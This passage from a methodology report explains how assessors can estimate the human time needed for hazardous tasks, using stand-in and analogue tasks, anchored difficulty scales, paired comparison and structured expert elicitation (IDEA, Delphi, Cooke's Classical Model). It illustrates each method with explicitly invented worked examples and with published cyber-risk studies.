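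These omissions are the main argument for treating a stand-in's time as a lower bound on the time the hazardous task would take. The evidence often supports this. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show whether participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project on their own. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, who can detect and counter an attack. Frank's report describes producing the nuclear material as a major technical problem in its own right, and the Nth Country Experiment ignored it completely.

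A stand-in can also add work that the hazardous task would not require. The Nth Country physicists began part-time and sometimes duplicated each other's work. The laboratory allowed them to communicate with its technical staff only in writing, so that the staff could not reveal secrets through their reactions. The physicists spent much time wording their requests and interpreting the replies. Frank thought they would also have benefited from defending their ideas before a larger group. A real national programme would not impose these restrictions on its designers.

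The physicists' motives may have slowed them too. They chose the harder of two designs partly because it was more interesting, and they wrote that they could have submitted the other much sooner. According to the National Security Archive, two laboratory colleagues who reviewed the design pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results. But all three physicists ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, so a less able team might have taken longer.

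The time taken on a harmless version of the task is a reasonable lower bound only for people of similar skill, with similar tools, working to the same standard, and only if the trial did not slow them down. RAND's novices needed more than eight hours for the harder chains, but that does not show a professional would. An assessor using the Nth Country figure would have to add time for materials and fabrication, and subtract time for part-time work, written questions and an unnecessarily ambitious design. Without an estimate of each adjustment, three person-years could be too high or too low for the design work, though it is almost certainly too low for a finished weapon.

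## Comparing the task with benign work of known duration

Stand-in tasks take a lot of work to build, and some hazardous tasks have no useful harmless version. An assessor can instead use analogue tasks, which may come from a different field if they are slow for the same reasons as the hazardous task. For example, to estimate how long an intruder would need to learn the control system of a working power station, the assessor might look at how long engineers take to restart an old factory machine without its manual.

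### Building an estimate from analogues

The assessor starts by listing the attributes that probably determine how long the task takes. For the power station task, these might be how unfamiliar the system is, how many steps depend on earlier ones, and how long the worker waits to learn whether an attempt worked. Specialists then score the hazardous task and some harmless tasks of known duration from 0 to 1 on each attribute. Suppose the power station task scores 0.8 for unfamiliarity, 0.5 for linked steps and 0.7 for slow feedback. These scores are invented, as are the scores and times in the table.

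| Timed task | Unfamiliarity | Linked steps | Slow feedback | Distance | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart an old factory controller | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 20 |
| Write software for a poorly documented sensor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 14 |
| Work out an undocumented file format | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 45 |
| Move a database to a new server | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 9 |
| Fix a fault in an unfamiliar website | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 6 |

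The distance column measures how much each task's scores differ from the power station's. To calculate it, the assessor squares the difference between the two scores for each attribute, adds the squares and takes the square root. The three closest tasks took 20, 14 and 45 hours, which gives a geometric mean of 23 hours. Using only the closest two would give 17 hours, and using all five would give 15, so the assessor should decide how many tasks to use before looking at the times.

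The last step is to adjust for differences that the attributes leave out. For example, the intruder might have to read the manuals in translation, which would double the reading time. If reading took a quarter of the time in the analogues, this raises the estimate by 25%, to 29 hours, and the range of the three analogues from 14–45 hours to roughly 18–56. The assessor should report that range because even close matches differed by a factor of three.

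This procedure closely follows one that Martin Shepperd and Chris Schofield published in 1997 for estimating the effort of software projects. Shepperd (2025) recalls in *Estimating software project effort using analogies* that they described each finished project by its features and averaged the effort of the few most similar to the new one, usually between two and five. They left out program length, which predicts effort well but which nobody knows until the project is nearly over. An assessor should likewise leave out anything that can be learned only by doing the task, such as the number of failed attempts.

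Shepperd and Schofield tested the method on 275 projects in nine data sets by hiding each project's effort in turn and predicting it from the others. Analogy did at least as well as regression, the standard statistical method, in all nine. Later evidence is less consistent. Shepperd cites one review in which nine papers found analogy better, seven found regression better and four found no clear difference, and a larger review in which analogy did better in 36 of 40 comparisons. He also admits that he and Schofield had wanted analogy to do better, which may have influenced their analysis. He adds that they reported their best results without showing how much accuracy varied.

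An assessor can run the same test on the table. With the file-format job hidden, the estimate from its three closest neighbours is 14 hours, but the real figure is 45. With the website repair hidden, the estimate is also 14 hours, but the real figure is 6. Averaging neighbours tends to underestimate long tasks and overestimate short ones, and five tasks are too few to prevent this. In the two data sets where Shepperd and Schofield checked this, accuracy only began to level off at about ten projects.

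### Structured analogies and reference classes

Most people who use analogies do so informally, and they may stop at the first one that supports what they already think. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a way to prevent this. Experts list as many similar cases as they can, rate how similar each is to the target case, and record how it turned out. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers. Across eight real conflicts, such as strikes and a hostile takeover, forecasts made this way were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts' unaided judgement.

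These experts chose from a short list of outcomes rather than estimating hours, and eight conflicts is a small sample, but the details still help in choosing whom to ask. Green and Armstrong (2004), in a working paper with the same title, report that guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Forecasts were right 38% of the time when the expert had thought of one analogy, and 56% when they had thought of at least two. When experts in the second group also had direct experience of their closest analogy, their forecasts were right 60% of the time, though that rests on only 23 forecasts. Long experience of managing conflicts in general did not improve accuracy.

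In 22 cases, the experts' own forecasts contradicted their analogies. Only 25% of those forecasts were right, while applying the administrator's rule to the same experts' analogies would have been right 45% of the time. An assessor should therefore ask people who have done several similar jobs how long those jobs took, then calculate the estimate using a rule fixed in advance.

There is some evidence that analogies also help people estimate durations. Green and Armstrong describe an experiment in which 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first recalled similar assignments were twice as likely to finish within their own estimate.

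Reference-class forecasting uses the whole spread of past cases instead of the closest few. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it, and Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for public works. A planner raises the budget until only an acceptable share of comparable past projects would have exceeded it. An assessor can do the same with hours, reporting the time within which half or 80% of comparable jobs were finished.

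Green and Armstrong retell Kahneman's example of a team designing a school curriculum. Its members expected to need between 18 and 30 months, but they took eight years. After they gave this estimate, Kahneman asked a colleague who knew the field how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years.

One remembered case is weak evidence of accuracy, but it illustrates why failures matter. If only 60 teams in 100 finish, the median time for all 100 is the time of the 50th team to finish, which is at about the 83rd percentile of the recorded successes. An assessor who collects durations only from completed projects will underestimate that median. Choosing the class is also difficult, because a narrow class may contain only two or three cases, and a broad one may contain mostly cases that have little in common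 with the task.

### An anchored scale of difficulty

When close analogues are scarce, an assessor can rate the hazardous task on a scale of difficulty and use a few timed tasks to convert the rating into hours. The idea comes from nuclear safety. *SLIM-MAUD* (Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues, 1984) describes the success likelihood index, a method for estimating how often power-station staff will make a particular mistake when there are no usable records. Experts pick the conditions that most affect success, such as training and the quality of information, and weight them. They then rate the task on each condition from 0 to 100, and the weighted average is the task's index. The method assumes that the logarithm of the probability is a linear function of the index, so two tasks with known error rates are enough to determine the line.

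Embrey and colleagues tested this for error rates, not durations, so using it for hours is an adaptation that needs its own testing. The experts would rate every task from 0 to 100 for difficulty, counting only what makes the work slow, and the assessor would fit

ln T = a + bS

where T is the time in hours, S is the rating and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose one timed task has a rating of 20 and took 2 hours, while another has a rating of 70 and took 40 hours. Then

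b = ln(40/2) / (70 − 20) ≈ 0.060

a = ln 2 − 20b ≈ −0.505

For a hazardous task rated 55, the line gives ln T ≈ 2.79, or about 16 hours. Each extra 10 points multiplies the time by about 1.8, so a rating of 50 would mean 12 hours and a rating of 60 would mean 22. The estimate also depends on using the logarithm, since a straight line in hours through the same two anchors would give 29 hours for a rating of 55.

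Any two points fit a line perfectly, so the assessor needs a third timed task to find out whether the scale works. Suppose the experts give one a rating of 45. The line predicts 8.9 hours, but the task took 14, about 1.6 times as long. There are several possible reasons:

- The experts may have underrated the task. A rating of 52.5 would have predicted 14 hours, so an error of 7.5 points is enough to explain the miss.
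- The relationship may be curved. If the assessor draws a separate straight line between the tasks rated 45 and 70, the estimate for the hazardous task rises to 21 hours.
- The person timed may have been slow. With the spread between people that METR's averages imply, one person's time will differ from the typical time by a factor of 1.6 or more about half the time.
- The task may be slow for a reason that the experts did not count as difficulty, such as waiting for a long program to run.

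The best-fitting line through all three tasks gives 19 hours for the hazardous task. That is a reasonable central estimate, but three points give very little information about the likely error. The usual 95% prediction interval runs from about 5 minutes to 4,700 hours. To narrow it, the assessor needs more timed tasks and times from several people for each.

Embrey and colleagues found that two anchors can be unreliable. Eight judges rated 18 tasks whose error rates were known. When the line was fixed using only the tasks with the highest and lowest error rates, its estimates correlated only weakly with the real rates. The task with the lowest rate was far from the line that best fitted the rest. A line fitted to all 18 tasks did better, and 12 of its estimates were within a factor of about three of the real rate. However, the same 18 tasks were used to fit and test this line, which makes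 it look more accurate than it is.

The ratings had a mixed record. In a pilot with six tasks, the correlation between the index and the logarithm of the error rate was 0.98. In the larger experiment, which began with 21 tasks, it was only 0.47. It rose to 0.60 when the researchers dropped the experts' weights and counted every condition equally, and to 0.71 when they also removed three poorly described tasks. The 0.71 is weaker evidence because they made these changes after seeing a disappointing result. Poor descriptions are a particular concern for hazardous tasks, since an assessor may have to withhold details.

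### Comparing tasks in pairs

Experts may find it easier to say which of two tasks would take longer than to estimate how long either would take. In paired comparison, each expert makes this judgment for every pair of tasks, and the assessor turns the judgments into a scale. Six tasks make 15 pairs, but 20 tasks make 190, so the method suits short lists.

One common way to build the scale, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each task a position and assumes that

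ln(p / (1 − p)) = position of task X − position of task Y

where p is the share of experts who think that X would take longer than Y. Suppose 80% of experts think the hazardous task would take longer than a timed task of 6 hours, and 30% think it would take longer than one of 24 hours. The hazardous task is then 1.39 units above the shorter task and 0.85 below the longer one. That puts it 62% of the way from the shorter to the longer, which on a logarithmic scale of hours is about 14 hours. A full analysis would also use the experts' comparisons of the two timed tasks with each other, and would allow for the uncertainty in each share.

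The answers also show whether each expert's judgments are consistent. An expert who says that A takes longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A is either guessing or switching between different ideas of what the tasks involve.

The method's weakness is that it measures how much experts agree, which is only indirectly related to how much longer one task takes than another. If every expert thinks the hazardous task would take longer than the 6-hour one, the formula places it infinitely far above the 6-hour task, whether the true time is 20 hours or 2,000. The timed tasks therefore need to be close enough in length to the hazardous one for experts to disagree about which takes longer. Paired comparison also needs anchors to produce estimates in hours, and its users usually choose the two-anchor method, which worked badly for Embrey and colleagues.

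### Differences that break an analogy

An assessor can usually correct for a difference between the hazardous task and its benign analogue if it makes each attempt slower. Correcting is much harder when the difference changes how many attempts people need or whether they succeed at all, because the analogue contains no information about that effect.

Safety precautions slow the work, but an assessor can correct for most of them. Hospitals and licensed laboratories do a lot of lawful work in protective clothing and under containment rules, so the assessor may find analogues that already include the delay. If not, the assessor can correct for it in the same way as for a stand-in.

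An assessor who compares a hazardous task with benign work can adjust for slower feedback. A programmer who needs ten attempts and sees each result at once might finish in an afternoon. If each result takes two days to arrive, the same ten attempts take about three weeks, although the hours of work barely change. The comparison fails when the feedback is also less informative. A programmer usually gets an error message that points to the faulty line, whereas someone who learns only that the finished product doesn't work may have to repeat every step to find the one that failed.

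Tacit skill is know-how that people pick up through practice and cannot fully write down. The measured time for an analogue may come from people who already had the necessary skill, in which case it excludes the months they spent acquiring it. If the specification describes a performer who has read about a hazardous step but never practised it, a quick job by an experienced technician is a poor analogue, even if the two procedures look similar on paper. Experts can also overlook tacit skill when they rate difficulty, because work that has become routine no longer seems hard to them.

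Concealment causes delays that have little to do with how hard the work is. An intruder might spend ten minutes on a change and then wait a week to see whether anyone noticed. The closest legal comparison is a red-team exercise, in which a company hires testers to break into its network without telling the staff who defend it. But the length of the exercise may reflect what the client paid for.

### Who chooses the analogues

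The choice of analogues can affect the estimate more than any calculation that follows. An assessor who thinks the power-station task is easy might compare it with the database move and the website repair and, after the same 25% adjustment, estimate 9 hours. One who thinks it is hard might choose the factory controller and the file format and estimate 38 hours. Both could argue convincingly for their analogues. For the invented model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1, the chance of success would be 30% on the first estimate and 10% on the second.

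Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine based only on a comparison with the British port of Milford Haven, which had not been operating long enough to prove that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

The distance calculation reduces this freedom but does not remove it, because somebody still chooses the attributes and their weights. Shepperd reports that treating all attributes as equally important usually gives worse predictions than selecting them carefully. A statistician can work out which attributes matter from hundreds of finished projects, but with only five timed tasks the choice is mostly a matter of judgement.

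A better safeguard is to have several people choose analogues separately. The assessor gives each of them the task specification and descriptions of the candidate analogues, without the measured times, and does not tell them what answer anyone expects. They write down their choices, reasons and any adjustments before they see the times or each other's work. If their estimates are 15, 23 and 30 hours, the choice of analogues alone changes the estimate by a factor of two. Working alone probably loses them little, since experts in Green and Armstrong who discussed their analogies took longer and were no more accurate.

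Having several people choose analogues independently cannot make up for a bad list of candidates. If the list contains only programming tasks, the choosers may agree closely on an estimate for laboratory work and all be wrong. Letting them add analogues from their own experience helps, provided that someone else looks up how long those tasks took.

### Estimates beyond the longest timed task

Averaging analogues can interpolate between the durations of timed tasks but can't extrapolate beyond them. No average of the five tasks in the table can exceed 45 hours, so if the power-station task would take 300 hours, the estimate before adjustments will be far too low.

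The anchored scale can be used to estimate tasks rated beyond the anchors, but this magnifies any error in the anchors. Suppose the longer anchor should have been 60 hours instead of 40, because the person timed was unusually fast. Correcting it would raise the estimate for a task rated 55 from 16 hours to 22, a proportionally smaller change than the one in the anchor. For a task rated 90, which is beyond both anchors, the estimate would rise from 133 hours to 234, a proportionally larger change.

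The kind of work may also change as tasks get longer. A job of several weeks can involve ordering supplies, dividing work between people and abandoning an approach that took days to try, none of which appears in a two-hour exercise. A line fitted to short tasks cannot account for these activities.

A task can also fall within the range for hours but outside the range for a single attribute. The power station scored 0.7 for slow feedback, and no task in the table scored above 0.6. That difference is small, but an assessor should check each attribute separately, because a close match on the others can hide an extreme value on the one that matters most.

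Extrapolation is hard to avoid for hazardous tasks that would take weeks, since even METR has few measured times for its longest tasks. An assessor could divide a long task into parts that each have timed analogues and add up the estimates, but the total would leave out the work of joining the parts. If the experts agree that the hazardous task is harder than every timed task, it is safer to report "probably more than 40 hours" than an extrapolated 133 hours.

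## Asking a panel of experts and scoring their answers

Analogues and difficulty scales use expert judgment only indirectly, and they work poorly for tasks longer than any that evaluators have timed. An assessor can instead ask experts directly how many hours the hazardous task would take. The assessor can't easily tell how far to trust the answers, because experts can be overconfident, misread the question or follow whoever speaks first. Structured expert judgment reduces these problems by fixing the order in which experts answer, discuss and revise their estimates. Some versions also test the experts on seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will learn.

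### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the protocol for conservation science, where decisions often depend on numbers that nobody has measured. The protocol needs few changes to be used for estimating task durations.

Suppose an assessor wants to know how long an intruder would need to learn the power station's control system, the example used for analogues. Each expert reads the task specification and privately answers four questions, in this order:

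1. What is the shortest that the typical time could plausibly be?
2. What is the longest that it could plausibly be?
3. What is your best estimate of the typical time?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the typical time lies between your shortest and longest?

Asking for the extremes first gets experts to think about what could make the task quick or slow before they settle on a best estimate. Hemming and colleagues also cite research in which experts were less overconfident when they stated their own confidence in each range, even though the analyst later converted every range to the same confidence level.

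IDEA does not specify whether a best estimate is a mean, a median or a most likely value, so the assessor should tell the experts that "typical time" means the average chosen in the task specification. The experts' ranges should cover only their uncertainty about that average, not the variation between the fastest and slowest workers.

Next, the analyst converts the ranges to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert answers 10 hours, 120 hours and 30 hours, with 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, Hemming and colleagues would stretch each side by 90/60, or 1.5 times:

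lower bound = 30 − 1.5 × (30 − 10) = 0 hours

upper bound = 30 + 1.5 × (120 − 30) = 165 hours

A lower bound of zero hours makes no sense for this task. Stretching the range by the same factor on a logarithmic scale gives 5.8 to 240 hours. If the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve on that scale, the 90% range is wider, about 3.5 to 450 hours. Hemming and colleagues accept a rough conversion because its main purpose is to let experts compare ranges during the discussion. Experts who think their converted range is wrong can change it in the second round.

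The experts then see one another's answers under codenames and discuss their reasons. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value so high or so low. The aim is to share evidence and check whether everyone understood the question the same way, not to reach agreement. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a final set of answers.

In a hypothetical panel of five, one expert first estimates 600 hours because she included weeks of waiting for a chance to test each idea. The specification counts only working time, so she lowers her estimate to 80 hours. Another expert forgot that the manuals are in a foreign language and raises his estimate from 12 hours to 16.

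| Round | Best estimates in hours | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12, 25, 30, 45, 600 | 142 | 48 |
| After discussion | 16, 25, 30, 45, 80 | 39 | 34 |

Hemming and colleagues report a similar real case, in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a coral reef. All but one put it at 0.50 or less, but the other answer was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14.

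The protocol suits a modest budget because the experts can do everything remotely. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants, though they cite evidence that panels gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12. They allow two to six weeks to collect answers and advise against asking more than 15 to 20 questions in one day. They also advise withholding background data until after the first round, so that the experts do not all start from the same number. An assessor who already has an estimate from analogues should therefore keep it from the panel until then.

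Discussion among the experts can reveal hazardous information. An expert who explains why a weapons step would take months may have to describe what goes wrong and how to fix it. The assessor can ask for general reasons, such as slow feedback or scarce equipment, and restrict who may read the written record. With these limits, some experts may be unable to explain fully why they disagree, which makes the discussion less effective at correcting misunderstandings.

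### Delphi and SHELF

IDEA modifies Delphi, a method that researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. In a traditional Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again, often for several rounds. They do not normally talk to one another. This prevents a senior expert from dominating, but makes it harder to discover that two people have imagined different tasks. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding one discussion to Delphi makes the answers more accurate.

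SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, gives the discussion a larger role. Experts first make private judgments, and then a facilitator helps them agree on a single probability distribution, meant to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This suits an assessor who needs a full distribution of possible durations, but it takes a skilled facilitator. The agreed distribution can also hide how much the experts disagreed. That disagreement matters for a hazardous task because there will be no measured time to settle it. The assessor should therefore publish the private judgments alongside the agreed distribution.

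### Why durations belong on a logarithmic scale

When experts disagree about how long a long task would take, their estimates usually differ by a factor rather than by a fixed number of hours. If one says 10 hours and another says 1,000, the arithmetic mean is 505. Changing the lower answer to 1 hour would only reduce the mean to 500.5, so the higher answer determines it almost entirely. The geometric mean is 100 hours, ten times the lower answer and a tenth of the higher one.

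The arithmetic mean also depends on how the assessor words the question. If the assessor had asked what share of the task a person would finish in an hour, the same two experts would have said 10% and 0.1%. The average of those answers is 5.05%, which implies about 20 hours for the whole task instead of 505. The geometric mean is 100 hours either way. It also matches the formula for a model's chance of success, which depends on the logarithm of human time. The arithmetic mean is still the right choice for some purposes, such as budgeting for many repetitions of a task, because slow attempts use up more hours.

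Pooling answers on a logarithmic scale reduces the influence of a very high answer, even when the expert who gave it is the only one to have noticed a serious obstacle. This is a good reason to discuss outliers before pooling. Hemming and colleagues would remove an outlier only if it was clearly impossible.

Researchers can pool the experts' ranges by averaging either the bounds or the probabilities that the experts give to each possible duration. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a task takes 5 to 20 hours, and another is 90% sure that it takes 500 to 2,000. Averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds on a logarithmic scale gives 50 to 200 hours, a range that both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging the probabilities describes the panel's beliefs fairly. If each expert's uncertainty is lognormal, the pooled 90% range is then about 6 to 1,700 hours, with most of the probability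 near the two ends.

Hemming and colleagues recommend averaging the experts' bounds because it is quick and requires no assumption about the shape of each expert's uncertainty. They acknowledge that later evidence, including Colson and Cooke's (2017) comparison using a database of 73 expert studies, favours averaging whole distributions. Averaging whole distributions is safer for hazardous tasks, because averaging the bounds can produce a confident estimate even when the experts deeply disagree.

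### What SaferAI asked its experts

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used IDEA in two published studies of cyber risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, for which SaferAI held a two-hour online workshop. The organisers invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but only seven answered every question.

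The experts considered a criminal group trying to create and deploy malware against a large company. They were told that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They then estimated its chance of success with a language model that could solve a particular task from Cybench, the set of hacking challenges rated by first-blood time, but nothing harder. They did this for five tasks, with 15 minutes for each, including discussion. On average they put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

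The experts received durations as part of their information (the five tasks had first-blood times of 7 to 330 minutes) and answered only with probabilities. The organisers excluded two experts' answers after conversations confirmed that they had misunderstood the question, a high rate for such a small panel. A panel estimating durations should probably start with a practice question to check that everyone understands what is being asked.

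In the larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues modeled nine kinds of attack and asked a panel of human experts about one of them, ransomware used against small companies. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to estimate the model's ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, making 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest value, a level of confidence and a written reason. An expert who gave all of these in both rounds would write down 400 numbers.

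The SaferAI team says in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) that one such model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. To reduce this burden, the team did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI, since AI could make little difference to them.

The ten factors the experts estimated covered the number of attackers, the attempts each would make per year, the chance of success at various steps and the damage from a successful attack, but none was a duration. Attempts per year comes closest to a measure of time, but an assessor cannot convert it into hours of work. A group that makes 12 attempts a year might spend a month on each, or two days on each and the rest of the year on other crimes. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain that they prefer probabilities to costs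 because costs combine time, money and knowledge, which are difficult to express in one unit.

The results still suggest that a panel estimating durations would disagree widely, especially about long tasks. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and that disagreement about quantities grew as the capability level rose. One likely reason experts disagreed more about quantities is that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a quantity, such as a duration, has no upper limit.

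The experts also varied in how closely the width of their ranges matched the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. Ideally, someone who gives an unusual answer would also give a wider range. Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between width and distance for each expert, and it varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The correlations don't show who was right, since the group may have been wrong.

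SaferAI gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one person took the test, and spotting a false number is easier than producing a correct one. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless want to replace some of the illustrative inputs in their own cyber model with IDEA estimates.

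### Cooke's Classical Model

The Classical Model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, tests whether experts can estimate durations, which an orderly discussion does not show. Along with the questions of real interest, the experts answer a set of seed questions whose answers the analysts already know. Their answers to the seed questions determine how much weight each expert gets.

For every question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall in a well-calibrated expert's lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

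In the invented example below, two experts estimate how long ten sandboxed intrusion exercises take, and baseliners have already completed all ten. Band 1 is below the expert's 5% value, band 2 is between the 5% and middle values, band 3 is between the middle and 95% values, and band 4 is above the 95% value. All times are in hours.

| Measured time | Expert A's three values | Band for A | Expert B's three values | Band for B |
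|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75, 3, 12 | 1 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5, 2, 8 | 2 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.25, 1, 4 | 3 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 16 | 2 | 2, 4, 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.5, 2, 8 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2, 8, 32 | 2 | 2, 4, 8 | 3 |
| 9 | 1.5, 6, 24 | 3 | 2, 4, 8 | 4 |
| 14 | 5, 20, 80 | 2 | 5, 10, 20 | 3 |
| 20 | 3, 12, 48 | 3 | 4, 8, 16 | 4 |
| 40 | 4, 16, 64 | 3 | 6, 12, 24 | 4 |

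Expert A's counts for the four bands are 1, 4, 5 and 0. Expert B's are 0, 2, 3 and 5, so half the tasks took longer than B's 95% value. The calibration score C measures how well an expert's counts fit the ideal shares:

C = 1 − F(2N · I(s, p))

I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s / p)

N is the number of seeds, s is the share of true answers in each band, and p is the ideal share, (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The sum runs over the four bands, and an empty band adds nothing. F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which approximates how much a perfectly calibrated expert's counts would vary by chance. C is therefore roughly the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly.

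For expert A,

I = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) ≈ 0.075

C = 1 − F(20 × 0.075) ≈ 0.68

For expert B,

I = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.867

C = 1 − F(20 × 0.867) ≈ 0.0006

Expert A's result is ordinary for a well-calibrated expert, while such an expert would get B's result only about six times in 10,000. The score does not show the direction of the error. An expert with counts of 5, 3, 2 and 0, who greatly overestimates how long tasks take, would score the same as B. The assessor should keep the counts, because a later correction might remove a consistent error in one direction.

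Calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges, so the model also calculates an information score. For each seed, the analyst finds the span from the lowest to the highest of all the experts' values and the measured time, then extends it by 10% at each end. For durations, it makes sense to measure this span in logarithms. The information score is

information = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is the same set of ideal shares and q is the share of the span that each of the expert's bands covers. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole span scores zero. Averaged over the ten seeds, A scores about 0.04 and B about 0.56. A's score is so low partly because there are only two experts and A's own wide ranges usually set the span.

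Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information. This product is about 0.026 for A and 0.0003 for B, so A gets roughly 99% of the weight even though B's answers are much more informative. Suppose A's middle value for a hazardous task is 40 hours and B's is 15. Pooling these on a logarithmic scale gives 24 hours with equal weights and almost 40 hours with the calculated weights. In practice, the model takes a weighted average of the experts' whole distributions. It can also exclude anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off.

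Ten seeds can reveal overconfidence as severe as B's, but they cannot detect milder cases. An expert with counts of 2, 3, 4 and 1 has missed three times in ten with ranges that should miss only once, yet the calibration score is 0.31, which gives little reason to doubt the expert. The score is even less reliable when the seeds are similar, because the formula assumes that the errors are independent. If all ten exercises involve the same kind of website, an expert who misjudges one will probably misjudge the others.

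Timed tasks also have a problem that most seed questions don't: the "true" answer may come from a single baseliner. Even if an expert knew the typical time for every task exactly and gave a range from half to twice that time, about three in ten individual baseliners would fall outside it, given the variation between people implied by METR's averages. The assessor should either use seeds that several people have completed or ask the expert to predict one person's time.

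A task that nobody finished can sometimes still serve as a seed. If every baseliner worked for eight hours without finishing, an expert whose 95% value was six hours was clearly wrong, but one who gave 20 hours may have been right or wrong. Leaving out all such tasks would remove the hard cases that are most likely to expose underestimates.

### Expert estimates of the time needed to find software flaws

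The closest precedent for estimating how long hazardous tasks take this way comes from software security. In *Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects*, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) used Cooke's method to estimate how long a penetration tester (a professional who attacks systems with their owners' permission) would need to find a previously unknown flaw in a software product. The experts considered 16 types of project, one for each combination of four security measures being present or absent.

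According to the combined estimates, two weeks of testing would give at least a 50% chance of finding a high-severity flaw, whatever the type of project. For some types, one ordinary working week would be enough for a 95% chance. Each measure made the work take longer, but none made a striking difference.

Asking about time in this way accounts for failed attempts, because a 50% chance of success within two weeks means that half the attempts take longer or never succeed. But the question covers only finding a flaw. To complete an intrusion, the tester would still have to write a program that exploits the flaw and then use that program without getting caught.

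The same researchers later combined the judgments of 21 experts on how long a professional tester would need to find a flaw in the way a company's web application handles input (Holm, Ekstedt and Sommestad, 2013, *Effort Estimates on Web Application Vulnerability Discovery*). The combined estimate for a 95% chance of success was seven hours if the developers had used none of four security measures, and 53 hours if they had used all four.

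An assessor cannot put the 7-hour and 53-hour figures straight into the formula for a model's chance of success, because they cover 95% of attempts and METR's horizons use a typical time. If a tester has the same chance of finding a flaw in every hour, the median times are about 1.6 and 12 hours. If times are lognormal with the spread implied by METR's averages, the medians are about 2.3 and 18 hours. Using the unadjusted figures would make the task look three to four times as long as it is.

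These studies show that security experts can give usable answers in hours and that Cooke's method can combine them. They are weaker evidence that the answers are right, because they report what experts expected, not how long testers took. Somebody could check the answers by timing hired testers on software whose owner has agreed to the test. *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, by Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012), compares expert assessments with observations, but of whether attacks succeed, not how long they take.

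### Does weighting experts improve the answer?

Weighting experts by their scores is worthwhile only if it improves the answers to new questions. Testing the weighted panel on the same seed questions that set the weights would prove little, because the weights favour whoever happened to do well on those questions.

Robert Clemen raised this objection in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He left out one seed at a time, calculated the weights from the others and checked the weighted panel's answer to the missing seed. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily have happened by chance. If the advantage is that small, an assessor may prefer to weight all the experts equally and avoid the work of preparing seeds.

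In his reply, Cooke argued that leaving out one seed at a time is unfair to performance weighting. When the missing seed is one that an expert got badly wrong, the expert's score on the remaining seeds goes up, so the expert has the most influence where their answer is worst. For example, leaving out one of the five tasks that took longer than expert B's 95% value raises B's calibration score from 0.0006 to 0.005. Leaving out one of the other five lowers it to between 0.0002 and 0.0004.

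Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reduced this problem by setting the weights with 80% of the seeds and testing the panel on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. On a measure that combines calibration and information, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Such a one-sided result would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

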